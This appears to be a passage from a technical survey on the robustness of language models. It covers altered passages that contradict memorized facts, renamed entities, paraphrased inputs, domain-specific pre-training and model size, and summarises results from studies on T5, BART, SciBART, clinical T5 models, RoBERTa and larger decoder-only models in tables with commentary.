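Li and colleagues get the pre-trained model's own answers by asking it each question without a passage, after a few examples that show it how to respond. To make the counterfactual passages, they use T5 XXL, the largest T5 model, to generate plausible false answers. When the question was which country Warsaw Pact officials met in to dissolve the alliance, T5 XXL generated "Russia", and a program then replaced "Hungary" with "Russia" throughout the passage. A passage can contain the right answer and still be irrelevant, because a search result can mention Hungary without any information about the meeting.

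Their test of whether a model follows altered passages is hard because it includes only questions that all five of their pre-trained models (two T5 models and three decoder-only PaLM models from Google) could answer without a passage. An output counts as correct if it contains more than 80% of the words in the replacement answer. The next table shows how often T5 XXL passed after fine-tuning on each of four versions of the data, none of which included counterfactual passages.

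| Fine-tuning data | Follows the altered passage |
|---|---|
| Correct answer as the target, whatever the passage | 37% |
| Own answer as the target for irrelevant passages, with any passage containing the answer counted as relevant | 51% |
| The same, with a stricter test of relevance | 54% |
| The same, without the TriviaQA passages, which came from a search program | 69% |

So matching passages and target answers better nearly doubles the score on its own. The same steps raised the score of PaLM 62B, a decoder-only model, from 15% to 52%. These results strongly support the view that poor training passages cause models to ignore their input. They also qualify the conclusion of Chen and colleagues that memorization comes almost entirely from fine-tuning, because the models had learned all these facts in pre-training.

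Li and colleagues attribute most of the full method's gain to the counterfactual passages. When they removed these from T5 XXL's training data, the model followed altered passages much less often. When they removed the irrelevant passages, it copied much more from passages that did not answer the question. Performance on ordinary questions stayed about the same. The full method also beat UnifiedQA v2, a T5 model fine-tuned on 20 question-answering datasets, so more ordinary training data does not replace the method.

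Training on false statements might lead a model to repeat them even without the passage. To check this, Li and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models the training questions again without a passage. T5 XXL gave the false answer 6.8% of the time, compared with 6.6% before fine-tuning, and the smaller T5 XL gave it 7.2% of the time, compared with 6.1%. A practical drawback of the method is that developers must build a new dataset for each model, because the target for an irrelevant passage is the model's own earlier answer.

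### Summaries of altered articles

The same conflict arises in summarization when an article contradicts what the model learned in training. Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, asked whether methods that make summaries more faithful to ordinary articles also help with altered ones. They fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS on XSum and CNN/DailyMail, then replaced one named entity in each test article and in its reference summary.

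Their main measure is the difference between two probabilities. They give the model the original article and the reference summary up to the entity, and record the probability of the entity's first token. Then they do the same with the altered article and the new entity, and subtract the second probability from the first. A model that relies only on the article should have a gap near zero. They also measure how much the factual consistency of the generated summaries falls when the articles are altered, using QuestEval, a score based on whether questions have the same answers in an article and its summary.

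They compared ordinary fine-tuning with

- filtering, which removes training examples whose summary names something that is not in the article;
- contrastive training, which teaches the model to distinguish correct summaries from ones with factual errors;
- contrastive training with altered articles, which adds copies with a replaced entity equal to 10% of the training set.

The table gives the results for BART. All but the last column are for XSum.

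| Fine-tuning method | ROUGE-L, original articles | Consistency, original articles | Probability gap | Drop in consistency | Probability gap, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.8 | 32.9 | 0.752 | 2.14 | 0.438 |
| Filtering | 31.5 | 33.4 | 0.685 | 1.35 | 0.374 |
| Contrastive | 33.9 | 33.3 | 0.742 | 2.19 | 0.435 |
| Contrastive with altered articles | 33.8 | 33.4 | 0.113 | 1.20 | 0.074 |

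Contrastive training makes summaries of original articles slightly more consistent but hardly helps with altered ones. Song and colleagues found the same with a decoding method that looks ahead for consistent wording, which they tried only on PEGASUS. It raised consistency on the original XSum articles from 32.9 to 34.1, but consistency still dropped by 2.40 on altered articles, compared with 2.43 without the method. A summarizer can become more faithful on original articles while relying on its memory almost as much as before.

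Filtering helps for the same reason that better search results help in question answering. If a reference summary names a person who is not in the article, the model can learn to produce that name only from memory. But filtering removes nearly two thirds of XSum's training examples, and BART's ROUGE-L falls by more than three points. Adding altered articles works far better and lowers ROUGE-L by only one point, all of it due to the contrastive training.

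The gain is less clear in the generated summaries than in the probabilities. On CNN/DailyMail, where models copy much of the article anyway, BART's consistency dropped by 0.56 with altered training articles and by 0.62 without them. This difference is within the variation between training runs. Song and colleagues also chose test entities for which the pre-trained model had a large probability gap, so the gaps of about 0.75 exaggerate the problem for ordinary articles.

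Some of the altered articles are hard to summarize correctly. In one, the Northern Irish village of Portballintrae replaced Turkey, but the text still mentioned the town of Kars and President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Most of the models wrote that police had arrested a woman in Turkey or had arrested her for insulting the country's president. A careful human reader might also suspect Turkey from these clues, so "Turkey" in a summary could come from the rest of the article as well as from the model's memory of the original.

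### Altered texts in 2026

Programs that alter passages still leave traces of the original answer. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) has about 99,000 altered examples for training models to follow a passage, compared with 30,653 in *DisentQA*. Its program replaces only matching strings, so a "he" that refers to the original person stays in the text even if the new answer is a woman or a company. *Faithfulness-QA* also suggests using the position of the replaced name to train a model's cross-attention directly, which would suit encoder-decoder models.

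Newer tests also show that partial changes can be harder than complete ones. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces the entities in documents that models must reason about, while keeping the documents logically consistent. Models scored significantly lower when all the names were invented. When the share of replaced entities was varied for Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy partly recovered once more than half of the names were new. This is probably because only documents that keep some familiar names can contradict what the model has learned about them. All three are prompted general-purpose models, so their results do not show how a fine-tuned T5 or BART would behave on the same documents.

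Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that make it rely on memory or on the text, hoping to adjust them directly. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that, in tests on the ParaConflict benchmark, attention heads can switch between these roles when the degree of conflict between memory and text changes slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not reliably make a model follow the text.

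## Comparisons of pre-training: general, in-domain and task-adapted

How a model responds to a new name or wording depends partly on its pre-training. Developers can start from a general model such as BART or T5, or from one pre-trained on text from the field in which they will use it, such as scientific abstracts (in-domain pre-training). They can also train the model on a large dataset for the same or a similar task before fine-tuning (task-adaptive pre-training). Wu and colleagues got their best BART model for keyphrases by combining in-domain and task-adaptive pre-training. But the models with in-domain pre-training lost more recall than plain BART when the input contained aliases or paraphrases.

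### Four versions of BART for keyphrases

A keyphrase model takes the title and abstract of a scientific paper and lists phrases that describe its topic. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on KP20k, a collection of about 500,000 computer science papers. Papers in its test set have 5.3 keyphrases on average, and 37% of these keyphrases do not occur in the title or abstract. A model therefore has to learn when to copy a phrase and when to supply one that is not in the text.

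Two of the four models were pre-trained on general text and two on scientific text, and one model in each pair had extra training on keyphrases. The table shows F1 scores that compare phrases by meaning instead of requiring the same words.

| Model | Pre-training text | Extra training on keyphrases | F1 by meaning, KP20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | General | No | 0.575 |
| KeyBART | General | Yes | 0.576 |
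| SciBART-large | Scientific | No | 0.587 |
| SciBART-large, task-adapted | Scientific | Yes | 0.597 |

Wu and colleagues trained SciBART from scratch on 171.7 million titles and abstracts (15.4 billion tokens) from papers in many disciplines. They built a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens from this text, since a vocabulary made for a field usually splits its technical terms into fewer fragments. They pre-trained the model with BART's span masking but not its sentence shuffling, and replaced a tenth of the chosen spans with a random token instead of a mask. The large version trained for 250,000 steps of 2,048 abstracts each, about three passes through the data, which took twelve days on eight GPUs.

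Other researchers made KeyBART by continuing BART's training on OAGKX, a large keyphrase dataset. They corrupted keyphrases in the input and trained the model to recover them. Wu and colleagues made the task-adapted version of SciBART by training it for 250,000 more steps on the same dataset. All four models were then fine-tuned on KP20k in the ordinary way, without altered copies of the training examples.

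### Recall after aliases and paraphrases

For the alias test, Wu and colleagues replaced keyphrases in the text with name variants that earlier researchers had linked to them, and left the surrounding text unchanged. This gave 8,905 altered inputs. For the paraphrase test, they compared recall on the 1,000 papers that GPT-3.5 had reworded. They used only keyphrases that occur in both versions of the text, so that only the wording around those phrases changed.

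| Test | Model | Recall before | Recall after | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases | BART-large | 0.476 | 0.410 | 0.066 | 13.9% |
| Aliases | SciBART-large | 0.531 | 0.420 | 0.111 | 20.9% |
| Aliases | KeyBART | 0.463 | 0.398 | 0.065 | 14.2% |
| Aliases | SciBART-large, task-adapted | 0.525 | 0.434 | 0.091 | 17.4% |
| Paraphrases | BART-large | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.010 | 2.3% |
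| Paraphrases | SciBART-large | 0.524 | 0.494 | 0.030 | 5.8% |
| Paraphrases | KeyBART | 0.466 | 0.407 | 0.059 | 12.6% |
| Paraphrases | SciBART-large, task-adapted | 0.522 | 0.487 | 0.035 | 6.8% |

Wu and colleagues report an absolute drop in recall of 0.131 for SciBART-large under aliases. This is evidently a misprint, because their recall scores give a drop of 0.111, which also fits their relative drop of 20.9%.

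SciBART-large loses more recall than BART-large on both tests but still ends above it. With aliases in the text, SciBART-large finds 42.0% of the phrases and BART-large finds 41.0%, so SciBART-large's lead shrinks from 5.5 percentage points to 1.0. With paraphrases, they find 49.4% and 45.3%, and the lead shrinks from 6.1 points to 4.1. SciBART-large is therefore still the better choice of the two for altered text, although aliases remove most of its advantage.

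Extra training on keyphrases has no consistent effect. KeyBART loses about as much as BART-large under aliases, but under paraphrasing it loses a share of its recall more than five times as large as BART-large does, and it scores below BART-large on both tests. With SciBART, the extra training reduces the loss under aliases and hardly changes the loss under paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues conclude that models with in-domain or task-adaptive pre-training have larger drops than BART-large, but KeyBART's drop is larger only under paraphrasing.

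Some of the smaller differences mean little. On average, about 3.3 of a KP20k paper's keyphrases appear in its text, so the paraphrase test covers at most about 3,300 phrases. The drops of 0.030 and 0.035 for the two versions of SciBART therefore differ by fewer than 20 phrases.

### Possible reasons for SciBART's larger losses

Wu and colleagues suggest that the models overfit to keyphrases that are frequent in the training set, and so miss less common variants. They did not test this, which they could have done by comparing recall for frequent and rare phrases. They also suggest that KeyBART relies on syntax and on the position of phrases in the text, which change when the text is paraphrased but not when aliases are used. SciBART may cope better with paraphrases than KeyBART because its pre-training covered many styles of scientific writing. Both explanations fit the results, but others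 might too.

Alternatively, some of the apparent failures may be reasonable answers. If the altered abstract contains an unusual variant and the model lists the usual term, a reader might accept the term, but the test counts it as a miss. Fine-tuning encourages such answers because over a third of the correct keyphrases in KP20k do not occur in the text. A model that knows scientific terms better could give them more often, and SciBART-large is better than BART-large at producing correct phrases that the text lacks, with an F1 of 0.057 against 0.047. Counting how often each model gave the original phrase instead of the variant would show how much this matters.

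The comparison also can't show that scientific text itself makes a model less robust, because SciBART differs from BART in its vocabulary and the details of its pre-training, and Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the two with different software and learning rates. It can't show the effect of size either, because all four models share BART's design and have about 400 million parameters. In their introduction, Wu and colleagues describe "stronger" models as more vulnerable to altered input, but they mean models with higher scores, not larger ones. They recommend data augmentation to reduce the losses in performance, but didn't fine-tune any of the models with it.

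SciBART-large lost its advantage on four smaller keyphrase datasets, where the models were tested without further fine-tuning. When keyphrases were matched by meaning, its F1 was 0.008 to 0.019 lower than BART-large's on three of the datasets and level on the fourth. The task-adapted version was roughly level with BART-large on all four.

Their full results also include an F1 for keyphrases that occur in the text, and SciBART-large scores lower than BART-large on this measure on all four test sets. But SciBART-large's scores match those of the smaller SciBART-base to three decimal places on every set, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The meaning-based scores are therefore a better basis for the comparison.

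### T5 models for medical text

Several teams have built T5 models for medicine, which provide more evidence on unfamiliar data. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compares a general T5 with 220 million parameters to two versions trained on MIMIC, a collection of hospital notes. On RadQA, a set of questions about radiology reports, the general model's answers exactly matched the correct ones 47.9% of the time. The version that started from the general model's weights and trained on 13 billion tokens of notes reached 50.7%, and the version trained from scratch on 40 billion tokens reached 53.1%.

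RadQA's reports also come from MIMIC, so this result shows an advantage on familiar text. In *Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?*, Li, Harrigian and colleagues (2024) retested the larger version of the model trained from scratch, which they call MIMIC-T5. They compared it with a general T5, FLAN-T5 (a T5 further trained on many tasks), and a clinical model made by training general T5 on biomedical articles and then on MIMIC notes. All the models have about 770 million parameters. The table gives accuracy for MedNLI and F1 for the other tasks, in percent.

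| Task | Source of the text | General T5 | FLAN-T5 | MIMIC-T5 | T5 trained in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | MIMIC notes | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| RadQA (questions) | MIMIC notes | 68.9 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 70.4 |
| CLIP (labelling sentences) | MIMIC notes | 63.9 | 64.3 | 66.1 | 63.5 |
| HOC (labelling abstracts) | Biomedical articles | 84.9 | 84.8 | 82.8 | 85.1 |
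| BC5CDR (finding disease names) | Biomedical articles | 82.9 | 83.3 | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| NCBI (finding disease names) | Biomedical articles | 85.1 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 85.4 |

MIMIC-T5 has the best score on all three tasks drawn from its own source, clinical notes, and the worst on all three drawn from biomedical articles. On NCBI, it is six points behind general T5. Its gains on the notes are modest, and against FLAN-T5 only the difference in F1 on RadQA is statistically significant. The model trained in stages performs about as well as general T5 on articles but gains little on the notes. Starting from a general model thus seems to preserve breadth but sacrifice some specialised skill.

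To test how clinical models do on notes from elsewhere, Li and colleagues had the models detect stigmatizing language about patients in another hospital system's records, which covered five specialties, including surgery and paediatrics. The clinical models did worse than the general ones, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the few notes available for pre-training. They also found that FLAN-T5 did especially well on clinical tasks when there were few training examples.

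General pre-training can even work better than specialised pre-training on text from the specialised model's own field. *How Important is Domain Specificity in Language Models and Instruction Finetuning* (Brokman and Kavuluru, 2024) compared biomedical versions of T5 and BART with general models of the same size. The models had to list related pairs in biomedical texts, such as a drug and a disease it causes, and an answer counted only if every name matched exactly. The general models usually scored higher. Further training on 32 biomedical tasks, a form of task-adaptive pre-training, helped BART about as much as a far larger general collection of instructions helped T5. Brokman and Kavuluru therefore recommend developing more biomedical task data for general models instead of building new biomedical models.

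Althabiti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining effective T5 generative models for clinical and biomedical applications*, found more benefit in specialised text. They trained five T5 models from scratch on different mixtures of hospital notes and biomedical articles. Training on hospital notes alone gave better results on clinical tasks than training on articles, and adding articles to the notes usually helped only slightly.

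Two of their models were trained on the same text but had different vocabularies, one built from notes and one from article abstracts. The model with the vocabulary from notes did better on tasks that require a close understanding of clinical language. Some of the effect of in-domain pre-training can therefore come from the vocabulary, and this may also be true of SciBART. But the notes in their training text came from MIMIC, which is also the source of the public clinical tests, according to Li and colleagues. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of how well the models handle notes from other hospitals.

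In *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026) report the most direct figures on how models handle text from a new source. They fine-tuned models to recognize reasons a person with HIV might miss doses of medication, such as cost or side effects. Most of the training sentences came from patient interviews and from a chatbot's users and training material. They tested the models on held-out sentences from these sources and on 1,000 sentences from online forums and a Quebec information service. The score is F1 averaged over eight categories.

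| Model | Held-out sentences | Sentences from new sources | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 0.83 | 0.68 | 18% |
| Clinical-T5-base | 0.77 | 0.58 | 25% |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.83 | 0.68 | 18% |
| Clinical-T5-large | 0.72 | 0.55 | 24% |
| BERT-base | 0.85 | 0.64 | 25% |
| BioBERT (biomedical) | 0.81 | 0.65 | 20% |
| BioClinicalBERT (clinical) | 0.83 | 0.63 | 24% |

Clinical-T5 starts lower than Flan-T5 and loses more, both in points and as a share of its starting score. Patients write in everyday language, which clinical training text may represent poorly. However, Flan-T5's advantage may come from its training on many tasks rather than from its general text. Ma and colleagues did not include a T5 without that training, so their comparison can't separate the two explanations. Among the encoder-only models, by contrast, BioBERT loses less than BERT and ends slightly ahead of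 it.

None of these medical comparisons is a paired test. Sentences from a new source differ in content as well as wording, and they may be harder, so a drop of 18% doesn't mean that the model mishandled 18% of inputs it should have got right. The comparisons between models are more informative, because the change of source was the same for every model. For T5, they mostly agree with the keyphrase study that specialised pre-training helps less, or even hurts, when the text differs more from what the model has learned. In the keyphrase study, though, SciBART kept a small lead.

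### Masking whole names during pre-training

Pre-training methods also differ in how they hide words, and this affects how well a model handles new names. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues tested three encoder-only models that answer a question by marking a phrase in a passage. They renamed the person, place or organization in the answer throughout the passage, question and answer. The new names came from other answers in the same test set or from databases of real names, or were random strings of letters. Each score is an average over five sets of new names.

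BERT and SpanBERT learned from the same text, Wikipedia and a collection of books. BERT learned to predict individual hidden tokens, while SpanBERT learned to predict hidden runs of neighbouring tokens, and also to predict each run from the tokens on either side of it. RoBERTa learned to predict individual hidden tokens, as BERT did, but trained for longer on more text. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on TriviaQA.

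| Names in the test | BERT | RoBERTa | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| From other answers in the test set | 59.0 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| From databases | 50.4 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Random strings | 25.4 | 35.6 | 51.9 |

RoBERTa and SpanBERT score nearly the same on the original names, and both lose 10.8 points when these are replaced with other names from the same test set. The new names are no less familiar, but the models can no longer use what they know about the original person or place, so the two models depend about equally on that knowledge. When random strings replace the familiar new names, RoBERTa loses another 32 points and SpanBERT only 16. SpanBERT's advantage is therefore in handling unfamiliar names, even though RoBERTa was trained on more text.

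The same pattern appears with people's names from different countries. On TriviaQA, BERT scored 9.8 points lower with Chinese names than with names from the United States, while SpanBERT scored 3.9 points lower.

The data used for fine-tuning made an even larger difference. With names from databases, BERT lost 2.4 points on SQuAD, where people had marked each answer in its passage. It lost 23 points on TriviaQA, where a program had matched passages to questions by searching for the answer. A passage matched this way may contain the answer without any evidence for it. Yan and colleagues suspect that models trained on such passages learn to rely on what they associate with particular names, much as Longpre and colleagues found for T5 trained on poor search results. The largest loss was for place names on TriviaQA, where BERT fell from 76.4% to 40.1%.

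Yan and colleagues then tried to improve SpanBERT by continuing its pre-training for 8,000 steps. They used its original training text so that any gain could not come from a new kind of text. They compared four ways of hiding 15% of the tokens. The method that targeted names hid a random entity half of the time and random spans otherwise.

| Continued pre-training | SearchQA, names from databases | TriviaQA, random strings |
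|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 51.9 |
| Hiding single tokens | 57.0 | 48.1 |
| Hiding whole words | 58.0 | 50.1 |
| Hiding spans | 57.9 | 54.1 |
| Hiding entities or spans | 59.3 | 55.5 |

Hiding entities gave the best results in both columns, but the gains of 1.4 and 3.6 points are not much larger than the variation between training runs. Yan and colleagues also report that some of their gains are not statistically significant. On SQuAD, where renaming had done little harm, all four methods slightly lowered the scores. Hiding single tokens made SpanBERT worse with random strings, so extra pre-training does not automatically help.

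BART and T5 are already pre-trained to fill in masked spans, so they may have part of SpanBERT's advantage. Masking whole entities might still help, but these experiments don't show whether it would reduce errors specific to models that generate their answers, such as giving a memorized name that isn't in the passage.

### The amount of pre-training text

SciBART was pre-trained on a fixed amount of narrow text, and a model trained on too little text might be sensitive to wording for that reason alone. Srikanth and colleagues measured the effect of quantity using versions of RoBERTa trained from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, along with RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion. The 1-million-token model has 45 million parameters, and the others have 125 million. After the same fine-tuning, each model answered human-written paraphrases of everyday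 reasoning problems, such as whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely.

Accuracy and paraphrastic consistency both rose with every increase in pre-training text. Up to 100 million tokens, consistency rose more than the gain in accuracy would explain, because wording accounted for a shrinking share of the variance in the models' correctness. Beyond that point, the share stayed about the same, and consistency rose only about as much as expected from the higher accuracy.

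SciBART was pre-trained on 15.4 billion tokens, far beyond the point where the rapid gains end, so its larger losses are more likely to come from the kind of text, the model's vocabulary or its fine-tuning than from a shortage of text. This inference is tentative, however, because Srikanth and colleagues tested encoder-only models that choose between two labels, and the text they varied was general.

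More fine-tuning examples, by contrast, lowered consistency even as they raised accuracy. Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on between 1% and 100% of three training sets, the largest with about 75,000 examples. Part of the fall in consistency is an artefact, because models trained on 5% of the data or less gave every problem the same label, which made them perfectly consistent and about 50% accurate. But consistency continued to fall as the models learned to make finer distinctions. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that it might rise again with still more examples, or with paraphrases in the training data, but they tested neither.

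Task-adaptive pre-training also adds many task examples, which could make a model more sensitive to wording. KeyBART's loss under paraphrasing is consistent with this, but training on the same keyphrase dataset hardly changed SciBART's loss.

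## Comparisons of model size

The keyphrase models that Wu and colleagues compared are all about the same size. Other researchers have tested small and large versions of the same model, and their results seem to conflict. Larger models usually keep a larger share of their right answers when researchers reword a question, but when researchers replace the answer in a passage, larger models more often give the answer they memorized instead of the new one.

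### Three sizes of T5 on database questions

The tests on Dr.Spider and Spider-Syn include T5-base, T5-large and T5-3B, which have about 220 million, 770 million and three billion parameters. Google pre-trained all three on the same web text, and the researchers fine-tuned them on Spider's ordinary questions, so they differ mainly in size. The table gives execution accuracy in percent. The Dr.Spider figures are averages over the nine kinds of rewording.

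| Test | Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.Spider | T5-base | 53.9 | 40.3 | 13.6 | 25% |
| Dr.Spider | T5-large | 63.6 | 50.9 | 12.7 | 20% |
| Dr.Spider | T5-3B | 68.2 | 54.9 | 13.3 | 20% |
| Spider-Syn | T5-base | 59.9 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 27% |
| Spider-Syn | T5-large | 70.9 | 57.4 | 13.5 | 19% |
| Spider-Syn | T5-3B | 74.5 | 65.3 | 9.2 | 12% |

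On Dr.Spider, the absolute drop is about 13 points at every size. The relative drop falls from 25% to 20% between T5-base and T5-large, but hardly changes between T5-large and T5-3B, which is four times as large. On Spider-Syn, the absolute and relative drops both shrink with each increase in model size. The drop in exact match on Spider-Syn also shrinks, from 16.0 to 13.7 to 12.2 points.

Gao and colleagues conclude that larger sequence-to-sequence models are more robust. Chang and colleagues reach the same conclusion because relative robustness accuracy also rises with model size on Dr.Spider. The absolute drop in accuracy stays flat as size increases, which is consistent with their conclusion because a larger model starts with more correct answers to lose and still answers more reworded questions correctly than smaller models do.

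The Dr.Spider averages combine different kinds of rewording, and the effect of model size differs greatly between them. The next table gives the relative drop for four of these kinds and for abbreviating column names in the database itself, a change the averages don't include.

| What changes | T5-base | T5-large | T5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rest of the sentence (control) | 12% | 7% | 8% |
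| Column word, replaced by a synonym | 37% | 26% | 26% |
| Column word, implied by a value | 42% | 29% | 24% |
| Column name in the database, abbreviated | 47% | 36% | 23% |
| Value, replaced by a synonym | 43% | 40% | 44% |

A larger model helps most when the missing connection is general knowledge, for example that cats are pets or that `rank-pts` stands for ranking points. It doesn't help with value synonyms, because the model's input doesn't show how the database spells the value. T5-3B answered 35.8% of the questions with value synonyms correctly, and T5-large answered 36.6%.

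RAT-SQL lost 31% of its exact-match score on Spider-Syn, while T5-3B lost only 17%. T5-base, which is smaller than the BERT model inside RAT-SQL, lost 28%. Size therefore probably accounts for most of T5-3B's smaller loss, although T5-base also started from a much lower score.

### Word-matching shortcuts

A model that relies on matching words will fail when a paraphrase removes the match. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measured this reliance in encoder-only models. One of their test sets, HANS, consists of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, and the model has to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. It follows in only half of the pairs. For example, "The lawyer visited the doctors" doesn't follow from "The doctors visited the lawyer". A model that only checks for shared words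 judges that the second sentence always follows, so it gets half of the pairs wrong.

Their score is the accuracy on the first half minus the accuracy on the second, so a high score means heavy reliance on the shortcut. They measured it after one and six passes through the fine-tuning data. The table also gives the average accuracy over the two halves, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Gap after one pass | Gap after six passes | Accuracy after one pass | Accuracy after six passes |
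|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.7 | 18.5 | 50% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 63.5 | 14.6 | 59% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.7 | 21.2 | 55% | 87% |
| RoBERTa-large | 18.4 | 4.2 | 91% | 96% |

In every comparison, the larger model has a smaller gap between its accuracy on pairs where the shortcut works and on pairs where it fails. Longer training also shrinks the gap, but BERT-base still did little better than guessing overall, because its accuracy rose from 4% to 44% on the pairs where the shortcut fails and fell from 97% to 62% on the others. For RoBERTa-base, longer training worked almost as well as using a larger model. These differences are hard to see on the standard test, where RoBERTa-large was only two points more accurate than RoBERTa-base after one pass through the training data.

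Bandel and colleagues found that larger models had a similar advantage in deciding whether a passage answers a question. Results on paraphrase detection were less consistent. After six passes over the training data, RoBERTa-large relied on shared words slightly more than RoBERTa-base did, and even the best model reached only 56.6% accuracy.

They suggest that larger models learn more from rare training examples, such as the few in which word matching gives the wrong answer. To test this, they measured how well the models predicted words in 3,000 unseen sentences before fine-tuning. On probable sentences, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 4% lower for the large version of BERT than for the base version, and 8% lower for RoBERTa. On improbable sentences, it was 15% and 33% lower. The result fits their explanation but doesn't show that better prediction of improbable sentences removed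 the shortcut.

### Paraphrased questions in decoder-only models

Larger decoder-only models also tend to be more consistent across paraphrases. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, had two large models paraphrase multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics, which gave three wordings of each question. Every wording appeared with eight different orders of the answer options. Choi's score, XParaCon, is based on the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings:

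$$\text{XParaCon} = -\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{StdDev}_i\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of questions. The table converts the scores back into the average standard deviation, in percentage points, so a lower figure means a more consistent model.

| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 10.7 | 11.5 |
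| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 10.4 | 7.4 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 15.8 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 13.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 11.4 | 6.1 |

Choi kept only questions that the smallest Llama model reliably answered correctly for some wordings but not for others. That model is therefore inconsistent on every question, which exaggerates the improvement in consistency from it to the next larger Llama model. This affects the other model families less, and their larger models are more consistent in three of four comparisons.

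The exception is Qwen3 on mathematics. Choi attributes the small model's result to its training on the outputs of a stronger model. The 30-billion-parameter version is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reported that mixture-of-experts models are generally more sensitive to prompt wording than ordinary models of the same family, and that sensitivity falls as size rises within a series.

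The accuracy results are less favourable to larger models. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Average accuracy across all wordings was 4.4 to 6.3 points below accuracy on the original wording, with no trend by size. The same loss in points is a larger proportional increase in errors for a more accurate model. The smallest model's error rate rose from 37% to 42%, while the largest model's nearly doubled, from 6% to 11%.

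On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, paraphrasing raised the average accuracy of the four smallest models by 0.9 to 2.9 points and lowered that of the two largest by 1.8 and 3.9 points. Faghih and colleagues note that small changes in average accuracy can hide large changes in individual answers. Depending on the benchmark, models gave conflicting answers within up to 47% of the groups of paraphrases.

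Wording still affects much larger models. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each answer option in several paraphrases instead of one. This reduced the gap between English and Spanish accuracy from 4.4 to 1.9 points for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 4.0 to 2.7 points for a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 model. Part of each gap therefore came from how the options were worded.

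Some changes affect small and large models in opposite directions. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that changing the forms of words in a summarization prompt raised the score of the large model Command R+ by 23.6% but lowered the scores of the small models Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B by about 16%. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that changing the prompt format for questions about images affected the larger of two Qwen2.5 models less than the smaller one, but affected the larger of two Gemma 3 models more.

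### Average and worst-case errors

A model's average performance on ordinary paraphrases can improve while it still fails on the least favourable wording. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Hallucination-R1*. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train a small model to write paraphrases. A paraphrase earned no reward if DeepSeek-V3 judged that its meaning had changed. Later in training, it also had to make a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answer a factual question wrongly to earn a reward.

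They trained two versions of the paraphrase writer, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They tested other models on the questions that each one had answered correctly in the original wording. For PopQA, a set of factual questions, the table shows how often each model failed after a single paraphrase and how often it failed on at least one of five paraphrases.

| Answering model | One paraphrase, smaller writer | Worst of five, smaller writer | One paraphrase, larger writer | Worst of five, larger writer |
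|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 30.1% | 77.4% | 37.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 29.5% | 73.6% | 37.3% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 25.1% | 66.2% | 38.1% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.8% | 48.3% | 46.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 7.3% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 17.6% |

With the smaller writer, larger Qwen models fail less often, but the 32-billion-parameter model still fails on at least one of five paraphrases for two thirds of its questions. With the larger writer, size makes no difference within the Qwen family on PopQA. Larger Qwen models do better on another question set, SimpleQuestions, where the worst-case failure rate falls from 87% to 71%. GPT-5 fails far less often than the others, but its worst-case failure rate is still 12% to 26% across all three question sets. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, so its lower failure rate can't be attributed to size alone.

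The two kinds of error also differ in how they are spread across questions. If GPT-5 failed independently on 7.3% of paraphrases, it would fail on at least one of five paraphrases for 32% of the questions. The actual figure is 13%, so its failures cluster on a small group of questions. For the smallest Qwen model, the same calculation gives 83%, close to the actual 77%, so a change of wording could make it fail on nearly any question it answers correctly.

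These rates overstate how often ordinary rewording causes errors, because the writer was trained to cause them. It was also trained against a Qwen model, which may be why the larger Qwen models gained so little from their size. The smallest Qwen model answered only 12% of the original PopQA questions correctly, compared with 69% for GPT-5, so some of the Qwen model's right answers were probably lucky guesses that any rewording could undo.

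### Larger models and altered passages

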